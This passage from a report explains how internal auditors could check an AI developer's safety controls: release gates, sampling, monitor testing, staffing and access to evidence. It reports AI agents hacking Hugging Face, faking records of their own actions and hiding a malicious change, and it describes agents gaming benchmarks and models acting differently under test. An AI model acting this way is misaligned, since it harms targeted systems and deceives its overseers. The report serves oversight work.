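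Quarterly audits would put a heavy load on the few people who run the tests, who would have to give interviews, find records and explain their work several times a year, in addition to dealing with outside evaluators. Gomez and colleagues say that such frequent audits are rarely documented even in high-risk industries. They would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas after a serious incident, an unexpected jump in a model's abilities or the crossing of a danger threshold, when repeated audits can show whether a fix is still working.

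For sudden problems, auditors can carry out an ad hoc review in six to eight weeks. It provides only limited assurance, a weaker conclusion drawn from less evidence. Auditors who started a review on the day of a release could report before the next major release, but too late for the model that caused the concern.

Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. The software could, for example, compare the digital fingerprint of the model that researchers tested with that of the model the company released, and alert the auditors if the two differed. Auditors would then learn on the day of release if the test had used an outdated version, without interviewing researchers. The comparison would not show whether the test was any good. The company would also need engineers to build the software, and it would have to protect the data collected and check that the software works.

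A developer could therefore audit its evaluation process in depth once a year, run a few automatic checks at every release and keep some hours free for ad hoc reviews. The yearly audit needs a fixed date, because evaluators are busiest just before a launch, and with launches this close together their managers could always say it was a bad time. If the date is in the plan, a postponement has to go to the board.

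### A year's plan with invented numbers

The staffing figures, scores and engagement hours in this example are invented. A developer has a CAE and four auditors who work only on safety, while a separate team audits finance. The separation matters because, in a shared team, legally required audits would usually take priority over safety audits when hours are limited.

The guide starts with 2,080 hours a year for each full-time employee. It notes that CAEs often spend about 80% of their time on managing and supervising. This CAE's remaining 416 hours go to leave and training. Each of the four auditors spends 560 hours on leave, training, meetings and quality reviews, which leaves 1,520 hours each, or 6,080 for the team. Of these, 480 go to following up earlier findings and monitoring risks, and the CAE reserves 800 for urgent requests, leaving 4,800 for planned engagements.

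The auditors rate impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, taking existing precautions into account. The score is twice the impact plus the likelihood, so the maximum is 15. The auditors combine release decisions with framework compliance, which reduces the nine safety units to eight candidate engagements.

| Candidate engagement | Impact | Likelihood | Score | Hours | In the plan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
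| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5 | 4 | 14 | 1,200 | Yes |
| Monitoring of agents | 5 | 4 | 14 | 1,200 | Yes |
| Security of model weights | 5 | 3 | 13 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Isolation of test environments | 4 | 5 | 13 | 700 | Yes |
| Release decisions and framework compliance | 5 | 2 | 12 | 600 | Yes |
| Internal use of unreleased models | 4 | 4 | 12 | 900 | No |
| Incident escalation | 4 | 3 | 11 | 640 | No |
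| Accuracy of published safety reports | 3 | 3 | 9 | 500 | No |

The five engagements in the plan take 4,700 hours. Internal use has the same score as release decisions, but the CAE left it out because it would need 900 hours and only 700 remained. Small changes in the scores would also matter. If the auditors had rated the likelihood of a problem with internal use at 5 instead of 4, it would have tied with weight security and test isolation, and the team could not have audited all three. Directors who want to question the plan should therefore concentrate on the scores near the cut-off.

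The omissions also make the remaining audits less useful. The team will learn whether the company's monitors detect a misbehaving agent, but not whether anyone responds to the alarm, because incident escalation is one of the omitted areas. The board could receive a favourable report on monitoring even if the company had no working procedure for stopping the agent.

The IIA requires the CAE to explain to the board why the plan leaves out a high-risk area. The proposal should also list the engagements the team would do next if it had more money. Here, a fifth auditor would add 1,520 hours. Together with the 100 spare hours, that would be enough to cover internal use and incident escalation, but not the published reports. The board could instead draw on the reserve for incident escalation, but that would leave 260 hours for emergencies, less than the 640 that two auditors need for an eight-week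 review. It could also hire an outside firm for one of the omitted engagements.

If the directors approve the plan unchanged, they accept the auditors' scores, a year without independent evidence from internal audit on three of the eight subjects, and the likelihood that some findings will be out of date before the year ends. No auditor would have examined internal use, so the directors could not treat an absence of bad news about it as evidence that all was well.

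## How would they test whether a safety control works?

A safety control can fail because its designers overlooked something or because people don't carry it out, and auditors test for these separately. A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its aim when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as written. A rule that could never stop a dangerous model lacks design effectiveness, even if everyone follows it. A control has operating effectiveness if such people do carry it out as designed, reliably enough over a period. A sensible rule that everyone ignores in launch week would fail this test, though an occasional lapse does not necessarily make a control ineffective.

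The most detailed public instructions for such tests come from financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. Its *AS 2201* explains how outside auditors should test a company's controls over its financial reporting, and its *AS 2315* explains how they should draw samples. Neither standard binds internal auditors at an AI developer, but the method works for any control that leaves evidence.

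An invented developer has a release gate, a rule against releasing a model above a capability threshold until someone has verified the required safeguards and signed off on them. The figures and events in this example are also invented.

### Turning the rule into criteria

This rule is too vague to serve as an audit criterion. "Release" could mean a public launch, a preview for a few customers or use by the company's own staff. "Verified" could mean that someone tested a safeguard or that someone read a summary. The auditors therefore go through the safety framework and the internal procedures, and agree with the managers concerned on what the rule requires:

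- Someone outside the product team compared the model's test results with the threshold and recorded the outcome.
- For a model above the threshold, the record lists every safeguard that the safety framework demands.
- Someone tested each safeguard on the version of the model that users received.
- A named person with the authority to refuse saw the test results and signed.
- The signature came before anyone outside the development and test teams could use the model.

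Small differences in wording can change an audit's results. If the last criterion said "before the public launch", a business partner could use the model for weeks without the audit recording an exception. Settling the wording first also stops managers from arguing afterwards that the rule never covered an awkward case. If the managers disagree about what the rule means, the auditors can already report that as a finding.

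### Walking one release through the gate

The auditors then do a walkthrough, following a single case from beginning to end with the same documents and systems that the staff use. According to the PCAOB, this is often the most effective way to understand a process and find the points where it could go wrong. At each important step, the auditors ask the people involved what the procedure requires and ask about other cases.

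The auditors choose a model released in March and trace its release from the product manager's request to the signature and the software tool that made the model available. The steps in between are the capability tests, the comparison with the threshold, the list of safeguards and the test of a filter that blocks dangerous answers about biology. They ask an engineer whether she could have released the model without the signature. She could have, because the tool's field for an approval number accepts any text. They ask the head of safety, who signs, what would happen if he refused. He has never refused, and under a procedure for urgent releases the chief operating officer could approve the model instead, without giving a written reason.

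The auditors can now judge the design. According to the PCAOB, a design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the existing control would not meet its objective even if it worked as designed. The release gate has both problems. Nothing physically prevents an unapproved release, and the urgent procedure lets an executive who wants the launch overrule the person who is supposed to be able to stop it. Some way to overrule that person may be necessary, but anyone who uses it should have to give the board a written reason.

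The walkthrough also shows that a model could skip every later check if researchers mistakenly placed it below the threshold, because only models above the threshold have to pass through the gate. The auditors therefore decide to include the models that researchers placed below the threshold in their tests.

### Four kinds of evidence

Auditors can test a control's operation by asking people, watching them, inspecting records or performing the control again themselves. The PCAOB lists these methods in order of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most. Asking people is never enough on its own to conclude that a control works.

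The auditors start by asking the head of safety and his deputy, separately, what they look at before signing off on a release and what would make them refuse. If the answers differ, the control may depend on who is on duty. The auditors also observe the next release meeting, although people tend to be more careful when an auditor is in the room, and one meeting is weak evidence about the others.

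A signature alone in the records is little or no evidence that a review control works, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms. Auditors need to see how the reviewer identified and investigated anything unexpected, what information they used and how they reached a conclusion. For the release gate, the evidence could be a list of the reviewer's questions with the answers, or a request for another test. The system's access log may also show that the reviewer first opened a 90-page test report four minutes before signing it. The log is better evidence than the reviewer's recollection because it dates from the time of the decision and the reviewer can't easily change it.

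Gomez and colleagues suggest several inspections of this kind. Besides matching the digital fingerprints of the tested and released models, auditors could read the raw red-teaming records and check whether the company fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the prompts that exposed it. They could also look for releases that went ahead despite a recorded, unresolved safety concern.

In re-performance, a specialist reruns the safeguard tests on a stored copy of the model and compares the results with the originals. This takes technical skill that few auditors have. Re-performing the reviewer's decision to sign off is harder. The auditors can give the reviewer's file to another qualified person, without revealing the decision, and ask whether they would have signed. Competent people may reasonably disagree about a borderline case, but if the second reviewer says the file doesn't contain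 enough information to decide, the first reviewer probably didn't have enough either.

The PCAOB expects auditors to gather more evidence for riskier controls. For a release gate, auditors could reasonably inspect the records of every release and re-perform the tests for one or two. They should keep copies of what they examined so that another auditor, from inside or outside the company, can check their conclusions. Even many approved releases only make it more likely that the gate works, but one confirmed release without approval is enough to show that it can fail.

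### Checking that the list is complete

The head of safety's register of models that have gone through the gate lists 14 releases above the threshold in the past twelve months. The auditors could check all 14 and still miss the worst failures, because a model that bypassed the gate would not be in the register. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts. The PCAOB warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and tells them to sample from a source that includes the omitted items.

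The system that runs the models for users is the better source here, because a model can't reach customers without appearing there. The auditors list every model version that this system has served and compare the list with the register. They find 17 versions above the threshold, three of which are missing from the register. Two of these are retrained versions of an approved model, and a product team regarded them as updates. The third is a preview for a business partner.

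The auditors also compare in the other direction, from the register to the system, and find that users received the approved version in all 14 cases. They repeat the threshold comparison for the nine models that researchers placed below the threshold, and agree with the researchers on all nine.

The head of safety signed one of the 14 registered releases eleven hours after users had access to it. For another, nobody can find the results of the safeguard tests. The company may well have run them, but the PCAOB says that auditors should ordinarily count an item they can't test as a deviation from the control. Otherwise, a company could pass an audit by losing files. Three more releases were missing from the register and nobody reviewed them, so the total is five exceptions in 17 releases, or 29%. If the auditors had checked only the register, they would have found two in 14, or 14%.

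### From exceptions to a rated finding

Auditors need to know the nature and cause of exceptions as well as their number. The PCAOB distinguishes misunderstanding or carelessness from a deliberate irregularity, which ordinarily calls for a broader inquiry. If the product team had called its models "updates" to meet a deadline, the auditors would have to check whether it had relabelled anything else.

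In this case, the team was following a procedure that covers "new models" without defining the term. The signature was late because the head of safety was travelling and had not told his deputy. Both failures were possible only because the release tool accepted a model without a valid approval. This is the root cause that the company most needs to fix, and better training and a rota would not address it. The missing test results are a separate record-keeping problem.

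The auditors must then decide how serious the finding is. Financial auditing has a scale with three levels, which the PCAOB defines as follows.

| Level | Meaning in financial reporting | A comparable weakness in the release gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deficiency | A control's design or operation does not allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements in time | A missing file of test results, with other proof that the tests took place |
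| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee reporting to know about | A signature given after release because no deputy was available |
| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that staff will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Models can reach users without passing through the gate |

The comparisons in the last column are suggestions, because no such scale exists for AI safety. A company with even one material weakness can't claim effective internal control over its financial reporting, and its outside auditor must say so publicly in an adverse opinion. A developer whose auditors found an equivalent weakness in its release gate would face no automatic consequence unless its board had agreed on one in advance.

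Two of the PCAOB's rules for using the scale carry over well. First, severity depends on what could reasonably happen and how large it could be, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Even if the safeguards on all five models worked and no harm was done, the next unreviewed model could lack a working filter. Second, compensating controls can reduce the severity of a weakness only if they are precise enough to catch the failure in question. A team that reads a small sample of conversations each week would probably not notice a missing filter in time.

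Gomez and colleagues give a format for writing up a finding, with a rating, the impact, a recommendation, management's response and an owner. The finding on the release gate might look like this, with a line added for the cause.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Of 17 releases, three bypassed the gate, one received its signature 11 hours late and one has no test results on file |
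| Cause | The release tool accepts any text as an approval number, and the procedure does not define a new model |
| Impact | A model above the threshold could reach users without its safeguards |
| Recommendation | Make the tool refuse any model whose fingerprint is not in the register, and count retrained versions and previews as releases |
| Management response | Agreed. We will change the tool by 30 June and review the definition |
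| Owner | Head of infrastructure |

Management has accepted only half of the recommendation, since reviewing a definition doesn't commit anyone to changing it. The auditors should ask for a decision and a date, and tell the board if they don't get them.

Auditors also need evidence that a problem has been fixed. When the head of infrastructure reports that the tool is fixed, the auditors can try to release a harmless dummy file without approval in a test copy of the system. If the tool blocks the file, the new design works, but the auditors can't yet conclude that the control operates effectively. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on a replacement control only once it has been in effect long enough for them to test it. Because major releases are months apart, the fix may remain unproven for half a year.

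### How many clean cases are enough?

Auditors can check seventeen releases one by one. Other controls operate thousands of times a year, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to a safeguard's settings. For these, auditors draw a random sample from the complete list of cases, preferably from the entire period, and ask how much finding no failures would prove.

Suppose the control fails with probability p each time. The chance that n randomly chosen cases are all clean is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The auditor picks the highest failure rate they could accept, called the tolerable rate, and wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the true rate is that high. With 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%. Solving for n gives:

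n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable failure rate)

| Confidence | Tolerable failure rate | Cases needed, all clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 22 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 |
| 95% | 1% | 299 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 95% | 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million |

At 95% confidence, the number of cases an auditor must test without finding a failure is about three divided by the tolerable failure rate, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. The formula assumes that the sample is random, that cases fail independently and that the auditor tests only a small fraction of all cases.

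The upper rows of the table are normal practice in financial auditing. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large accounting firms and found that the firms' usual inputs implied samples of 22 to 59 items for tests of controls. The firms typically planned for no exceptions. The PCAOB gives a similar example, in which 60 items without an exception may be enough for a tolerable rate of 5%, while two or more exceptions may be too many. At 90% confidence, a sample of 25 items without an exception shows only that the failure rate is below about 8.8%.

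The surveyed firms disagreed about what to do when an exception turns up. Two told Christensen and colleagues that auditors may double the sample and accept the control if they find no more exceptions. One exception in 118 items is still strong evidence of an exception rate below 5%, so the arithmetic supports this. Another firm typically doesn't extend the sample, because it expects to find more exceptions. The second approach is better for a safety control, because until auditors know what caused the exception, they can't tell whether the problem affects one case or every case of a certain kind.

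An auditor of invoices can accept a control that fails up to 5% of the time. Most invoices that lack a second approval are still correct, so the PCAOB expects misstatements to be rarer than deviations from the control. A wrong payment costs a limited amount, and the company can often get the money back. Later checks, such as a comparison with the bank statement, will catch some errors.

Containment, meaning the barriers that keep an AI agent inside the systems where it is meant to work, differs on each of these points. A clean sample of 299 can't rule out a failure rate of just under 1%, which would mean almost ten escapes a year if agents run up against a barrier 1,000 times a year. One escape may cause serious and possibly irreversible harm. Unlike an invoice clerk's scattered mistakes, these failures aren't random, because an agent that keeps trying different ways to finish a task can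 end up at the one weak point that the sample missed.

The PCAOB lets auditors accept the uncertainty of a sample when examining everything would cost too much compared with the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, they have to examine everything. For containment, that would usually mean using software that checks each event as it happens.

Using several barriers also reduces the number of test cases needed. Two barriers that each fail less than 1% of the time would fail together less than once in 10,000 times, provided their failures are independent. Demonstrating this directly would take about 30,000 cases without a failure, whereas testing each barrier separately would take about 600 in total, with a little less confidence in the result. This works only if the failures are independent, and if the same administrator's password opens both barriers, they are effectively one. The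 auditors would do better to look for such shared causes of failure than to test another few hundred cases.

### Where the method runs out

A perfect record at the release gate is weak evidence about future releases, because there are few past ones. A developer that released three major models in a year and handled all three correctly has shown, at 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below 63%. Auditors who examined all three know what happened, but the board mainly wants to know whether the gate will work for the fourth. The auditors could add cases through rehearsals, such as sending through the gate an invented release whose file is missing a safeguard, to see whether the reviewer refuses it. Ordinary records may never show this, since the head of safety in the example has never had to refuse a release.

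Another difficulty is that controls change. If the company rewrites a procedure every month, a sample of 60 cases spread over the year covers twelve different procedures with five cases each, and five cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 45%, at 95% confidence. The auditors could test the latest version alone, but by the time they report there will be a newer one. They would do better to test how the company makes changes, since that process should change less often. They can check who approves a new version, whether anyone tests it before it replaces the old one and whether staff know which version is in force.

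Solving both problems would still not show that the criteria are worth meeting. Financial auditors must use the same suitable, recognised framework as the company's management, usually one by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which accounting bodies set up. By contrast, an AI developer writes its own thresholds and list of required safeguards. If it set a threshold too high, dangerous models would never reach the gate, and the gate's record would show no failures. Auditors can partly compensate by judging the design against the harm the rule is meant to prevent, comparing the threshold with those of other developers, and checking whether the company relaxed it shortly before a release that would otherwise have crossed it. But they can't supply a standard that the field has not agreed on, and how much they notice depends on who does the audit.

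The PCAOB reasons that fully automated controls don't generally break down through human failure. Auditors who have tested one can therefore rely on it in later years without repeating the tests, provided they verify that it hasn't changed and the company properly controls who can change or access its programs. The repaired release tool qualifies because it only checks whether a model's fingerprint is in the register. A filter that uses a machine-learning model to recognise dangerous requests is automated too, but it can be right about one request and wrong about a slightly different one. Its error rate can also rise when users start asking different things, even if nobody changes the program. Testing it once would not be enough, so the auditors would need something closer to the validation that banks carry out on their models.

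The most unusual problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The sampling formula treats the tested cases as typical of the rest, which is reasonable for invoices because they don't change when an auditor examines them. If a model can recognise a test, 10,000 clean results may show only how it behaves when it recognises one, and a larger sample wouldn't help. Auditors can ask how the company looks for this ability and whether the evaluators' report mentions it. They can also compare test results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use. If the company can't rule the problem out, the auditors should say that they have tested the evaluation procedure and can't vouch for the result.

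### A monitor that flags agent actions

Suppose the same developer has software that watches its AI agents, flags suspicious actions and sends each alert to a human reviewer. The developer had no serious incidents last year, and its managers take this as proof that the monitor works. The PCAOB doesn't accept this reasoning for financial controls. The absence of errors may affect how much testing auditors do, but they still have to test the control directly.

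The auditors first check how much agent activity the monitor covers. As with the releases, the monitor's own records can't show which agents it missed, so the auditors list all agent sessions from the system that assigns computing power or access rights and compare them with the sessions the monitor received. They also check which kinds of action the monitor records, because one that records every command but no outgoing messages covers only part of what an agent does.

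Next, the auditors test how alerts are handled by drawing a random sample and tracing each alert to a reviewer, a decision and a time. An alert with no recorded reason for closing it counts as an exception. They then ask another qualified person to judge some of the alerts that reviewers dismissed as harmless, without telling that person the first decision.

None of this shows what the monitor missed. The auditors could examine a random sample of actions it did not flag, but if only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 299 would almost certainly contain none. They can instead seed test cases, inserting harmless actions that imitate prohibited ones and counting how many the company catches. Because the auditors produce these actions themselves, the result doesn't depend on a model misbehaving. The reviewers should not know which alerts are seeded, and the team that built the monitor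 should not choose the cases, since it would tend to choose the kinds it had already thought of. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of action tested.

The auditors insert 60 such actions, and the monitor flags 57 of them, or 95%. The monitoring team might report this figure to the board, but the reviewers escalate only 45 of the 57 within the required time. The PCAOB tells auditors to treat controls that work only in combination as a single procedure, and on that basis the company catches 45 of 60, or 75%. A better monitor could have prevented at most three of the 15 misses, because the reviewers received the other 12 and either closed them as harmless or got to them too late.

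## Who could do the work, and what would they need to know and see?

To test a monitor by planting realistic cases, auditors need to know what a misbehaving AI agent might try, and they need permission to imitate it on the company's systems. Few internal auditors have that knowledge, and a developer may hesitate to give an outsider that permission.

### What each kind of audit demands

Much of the work takes little knowledge of machine learning. To check whether the head of safety signed before a release, an auditor has to compare records, notice an odd timestamp and keep asking when an answer is vague. Tracing an alert from the person who first saw it to the person who could have stopped the agent takes the same skills. Gomez and colleagues point out that IT auditors can use frameworks they already know for access controls and logging, such as the US government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework.

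Audits of dangerous-capability tests need specialists. Gomez and colleagues suggest a control test to confirm that evaluators used rigorous elicitation, meaning that they tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. An auditor can't judge this without knowing how much a model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. In other suggested tests, auditors could search the history of the training code for undocumented changes, or trace a worrying answer back to the training data that led to it. For that, they must be able to read code and recognise an unusual change.

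Suppose a safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 50 hacking tasks. A new model solves 16, or 32%. An auditor with no background in evaluation confirms that the researchers tested the right version, ran all 50 tasks and sent the results to the risk team before the release. Everyone followed the procedure, so the auditor reports no finding.

An auditor who has run such tests would also open the transcripts of the 34 failures. In nine of them, the model was still making progress when it reached the step limit. In another six, it broke into the target, but the grading software rejected its answer's format, which the prompt never specified. The auditor asks the researchers to repeat these 15 runs with a higher step limit and a clearer prompt. The model solves 11 of them, bringing the total to 27 out of 50, or 54%, and the stronger safeguards apply.

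The specialist would also question why the researchers gave the model only one attempt at each task, since a criminal can keep trying. A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The specialist would also question the small sample. If the model had solved 22 of the 50 tasks (44%), the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 30% to 58%, so the test could not have shown that the model was below the threshold.

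Some benchmark tasks may be impossible, so an auditor who assumes that a perfect score is 100% could badly underestimate a model. The ExploitGym benchmark asks models to attack software through a specified flaw. Its creators estimate that about 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, a model that solves 45% of all the tasks has solved 69% of the possible ones.

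Scores can also be too high. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes an agent that came across the benchmark's page during a web search and took the answer from it. Another agent failed to process a file and submitted a made-up fixed value instead. Shortcuts like these make a model look more dangerous than it is on a dangerous-capability test, but would make it look safer on a test of something desirable, such as skill at spotting attacks. The auditor has to read the logs to find them.

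### Two ways to build the team

Schuett thinks, though not from a count, that few people have expertise in both AI and internal audit, partly because internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance. The number needed may also be small. If ten developers each wanted three specialists, they would need only thirty people, although the developers' own safety teams would be competing to hire them.

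One of Schuett's two routes is to hire professional auditors and train them in AI. They already know how to check whether a list is complete, and they are used to defending a finding when an executive objects. They could start auditing release approvals and incident escalation almost immediately. Training them to audit capability tests would take much longer, and there is no settled method to teach. Schuett wrote in 2024 that audit methodologies for frontier AI did not yet exist and that new ones might quickly become outdated. After a short course, an auditor might know that elicitation matters and still accept a researcher's assurance that a test's step limit was generous.

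The other route is to train AI specialists in audit. Schuett has AI governance experts in mind, but for capability tests the developer would need people who have run evaluations. They would probably notice the step limit. They might find the auditor's role harder to learn than audit techniques, because researchers usually want to fix the flaws they discover, and an auditor has to report them and leave the repair to management. Researchers may also overlook duller problems, such as a missing signature.

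Schuett recommends combining both routes. He cites Stoel and colleagues (2012), who identified auditors' technical competence and good relationships with the people they audit as factors in the quality of IT audits. The researchers and professional auditors would need to work on the same engagements. If the researchers examined only models and the professional auditors only paperwork, nobody would check whether the executives who approved a release had understood the test results.

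Borrowing experts from a safety team is quicker but makes the audit less objective. The IIA's 12-month rule would stop them from auditing their own recent work, but an evaluator on a three-month loan knows they will soon return to the colleagues they are auditing, under the same manager. The company could borrow people only from teams that had no part in the tests under audit. It could also let the borrowed expert explain how a test works while permanent auditors write the conclusions, though the auditors would then depend on the expert's account. Every loan also takes someone away from safety work, so a developer that lends two of its six evaluators to internal audit will do less testing.

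### Employees, outside specialists or both

A company can employ its own internal auditors, hire an outside firm to do almost all the work (outsourcing), or keep its own audit unit and bring in outside specialists for some engagements (co-sourcing). Gomez and colleagues rate the three arrangements as follows. Lower ratings are better in every column.

| Arrangement | Doubts about independence | Gaps in expertise | Risk to information security | Cost and rigidity |
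| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company well, can follow up findings over several years, and can work inside its security systems. Their weakness is that outsiders may not see them as independent. Gomez and colleagues cite surveys in which people trusted external assurance more.

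An outside firm can start quickly and brings tested methods and experience from other companies. But it knows less about the developer's technology and culture, and the developer would have to share more sensitive material with it. The low rating for doubts about its independence seems generous to the firm, since Gomez and colleagues themselves mention the conflict of interest that arises when a firm also sells consultancy or software to its audit client. Even without such sales, the firm may be reluctant to criticize a client whose contract it wants to renew.

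Gomez and colleagues recommend an in-house chief audit executive (CAE) who can call on outside specialists. The CAE keeps control of the charter, the audit plan and the follow-up, and uses outsiders for subjects such as sabotage by AI models, so the company doesn't have to employ an expert on each. The CAE can also reserve the most sensitive records for employees and give outsiders written answers or checklists. They compare this with METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. This protects secrets, but it makes the reliability of the outsider's conclusion depend on the company's answers.

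Gomez and colleagues regard co-sourcing's main disadvantage as being harder to coordinate, which the ratings leave out. For instance, an outside specialist might conclude that a capability test was too weak, while the in-house auditors accept the researchers' defence of it. The contract should require that the audit committee see the specialist's view even if the CAE disagrees. The CAE also needs at least one employee who can judge the specialists' work. Without one, the CAE, like a part-time board, would be relying on experts whose claims they can't check.

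A company can change how it staffs internal audit as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its entire internal audit function in 2018, moved to co-sourcing and had a largely in-house team by 2024. An AI developer could take the same path for audits of governance and ordinary IT. Doing so for audits of its models would be riskier, because the developer would be sharing its most sensitive material with outsiders when its own auditors were least able to supervise them.

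### Four kinds of information

Auditors can draw only the conclusions their evidence supports. Gomez and colleagues suggest a form of access for each kind of evidence in a classification by Homewood and colleagues (2025).

| Information | Examples | What auditors can judge with it | Suggested access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is supposed to decide | Ordinary company systems |
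| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether a control's design is sound | Ordinary systems, with a confidentiality agreement and limits on handling documents |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff carry out the control | Controlled access, with agreed rules for interviews and supervised review of messages |
| Technical | Model weights, system logs, test results, code | Whether models and systems behave as staff report | Secure room or system, time limits, monitoring of each session |

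At the invented developer with the faulty release gate, auditors could have criticised the gate's design with only the first two kinds of information. They needed the records of the system that serves the models to learn that models were already bypassing the gate.

Limited access can still be useful. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether people could retrain an openly released model, gpt-oss-120b, to make it dangerous. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR could recommend improvements from the documentation alone, without the model's weights. If auditors can't get the technical information they need, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

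Developers can reduce the security risk in several ways without refusing access. With tiered access, generalist auditors can read policies and personnel records, while only technical evaluators may see red-teaming logs or unreleased models. Developers can also set up a clean room, a closed physical or virtual environment where evaluators can examine material but not take it away. The developer cuts the internet connection, disables copying and screenshots, and logs everything the evaluators do. Evaluators would have to view the most sensitive items in a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

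A company can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they can make. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined the private reasoning of two OpenAI models under both limits.

Each of these protections can weaken the audit. If auditors may run only 50 cases, then even if all of them come out clean, the auditors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5.8%. When the security team monitors auditors' sessions, its log would show executives which records the auditors were reading, and the auditors also audit the security team. The company could store these logs where managers can't open them without the audit committee's consent. The supervisor who sits in when auditors review messages should not be the manager whose team wrote them.

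Many tests don't require access to the most dangerous material. For example, auditors can compare the fingerprints of the tested and released models by watching an engineer compute both, without having a copy of the weights.

Auditors also need to decide for themselves which records to examine. In the Hugging Face review, METR first worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers then sampled the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI later supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. With this set, the reviewers traced 93 out of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them,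 and they discovered that agents had faked some of the records of their own actions. A search for known signs of a problem tends to miss unknown ones, so OpenAI's first selection need not have been an attempt to hide anything.

Companies can limit interviews in the same way. Mother Jones reports that under terms OpenAI announced in November 2026, the company will choose which employees Apollo Research may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. An internal audit function that accepted such terms would not have the unrestricted access the IIA expects.

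### AI tools as audit assistants

Schuett suggests that AI could make up for some of the auditors' missing skills, as it already supports internal audit in other companies. Auditors at an AI developer may also need AI simply to get through the volume of records. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts in the Hugging Face review contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. At six hours per novel, reading them once would keep about 40 auditors busy for a year, if each worked 1,520 hours, but the review had three reviewers and six days.

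They therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the reviewers found hard to check because they often couldn't understand a passage without its context. METR lists several errors that took time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the faked records. After the reviewers found examples in a follow-up analysis, they ran a search for tampering, and further work on the results found at least 96 cases.

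The agents were also too lenient towards the models they were investigating. One attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The agent that analysed the change didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to look again, said that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other attackers had approved the change. METR found no evidence that its analysis agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

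Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the reviewer who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He said that the reviewers checked the most important claims by hand and had the agents set out their evidence clearly enough to follow. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the reviewers could not have done the work in six days without AI.

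Auditors can expect the best results from AI on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that AI agents at the developers it studied could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. The agents did much worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to anticipate an opponent. An AI tool could compare the model versions in two systems and list the mismatches for an auditor to confirm, but a person should still judge whether a manager's reason for a late signature is honest.

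*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing AI safety research could make systematic mistakes on tasks without clear criteria, even if they aren't trying to mislead anyone, and that people could combine the agents' results into an overconfident safety assessment. An audit opinion also combines many findings, so an auditor who used AI for each of them would need to know how often the tool is wrong.

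Before relying on the tool, auditors could measure how often it misses problems by planting known ones in a set of transcripts, as they would to test a monitor. They should also read a random sample of the transcripts in which the tool found nothing.

Internal auditors would also need computing power and suitable access to models. The Hugging Face reviewers used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also had to give them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally block content about hacking, because the filters had interfered with the analysis. Internal auditors would be less independent if they relied on a research or product team for these resources, so the board should approve their computing budget along with their salaries.

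About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol. An audit team that uses its employer's model may be using it to assess copies of itself. Using a competitor's model would avoid this but could mean sending the competitor confidential records. The auditors could instead run an openly available model from another developer on the company's own computers, alongside their employer's model, and read the transcripts on which the two disagree.

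## What does the auditing of bank models show?

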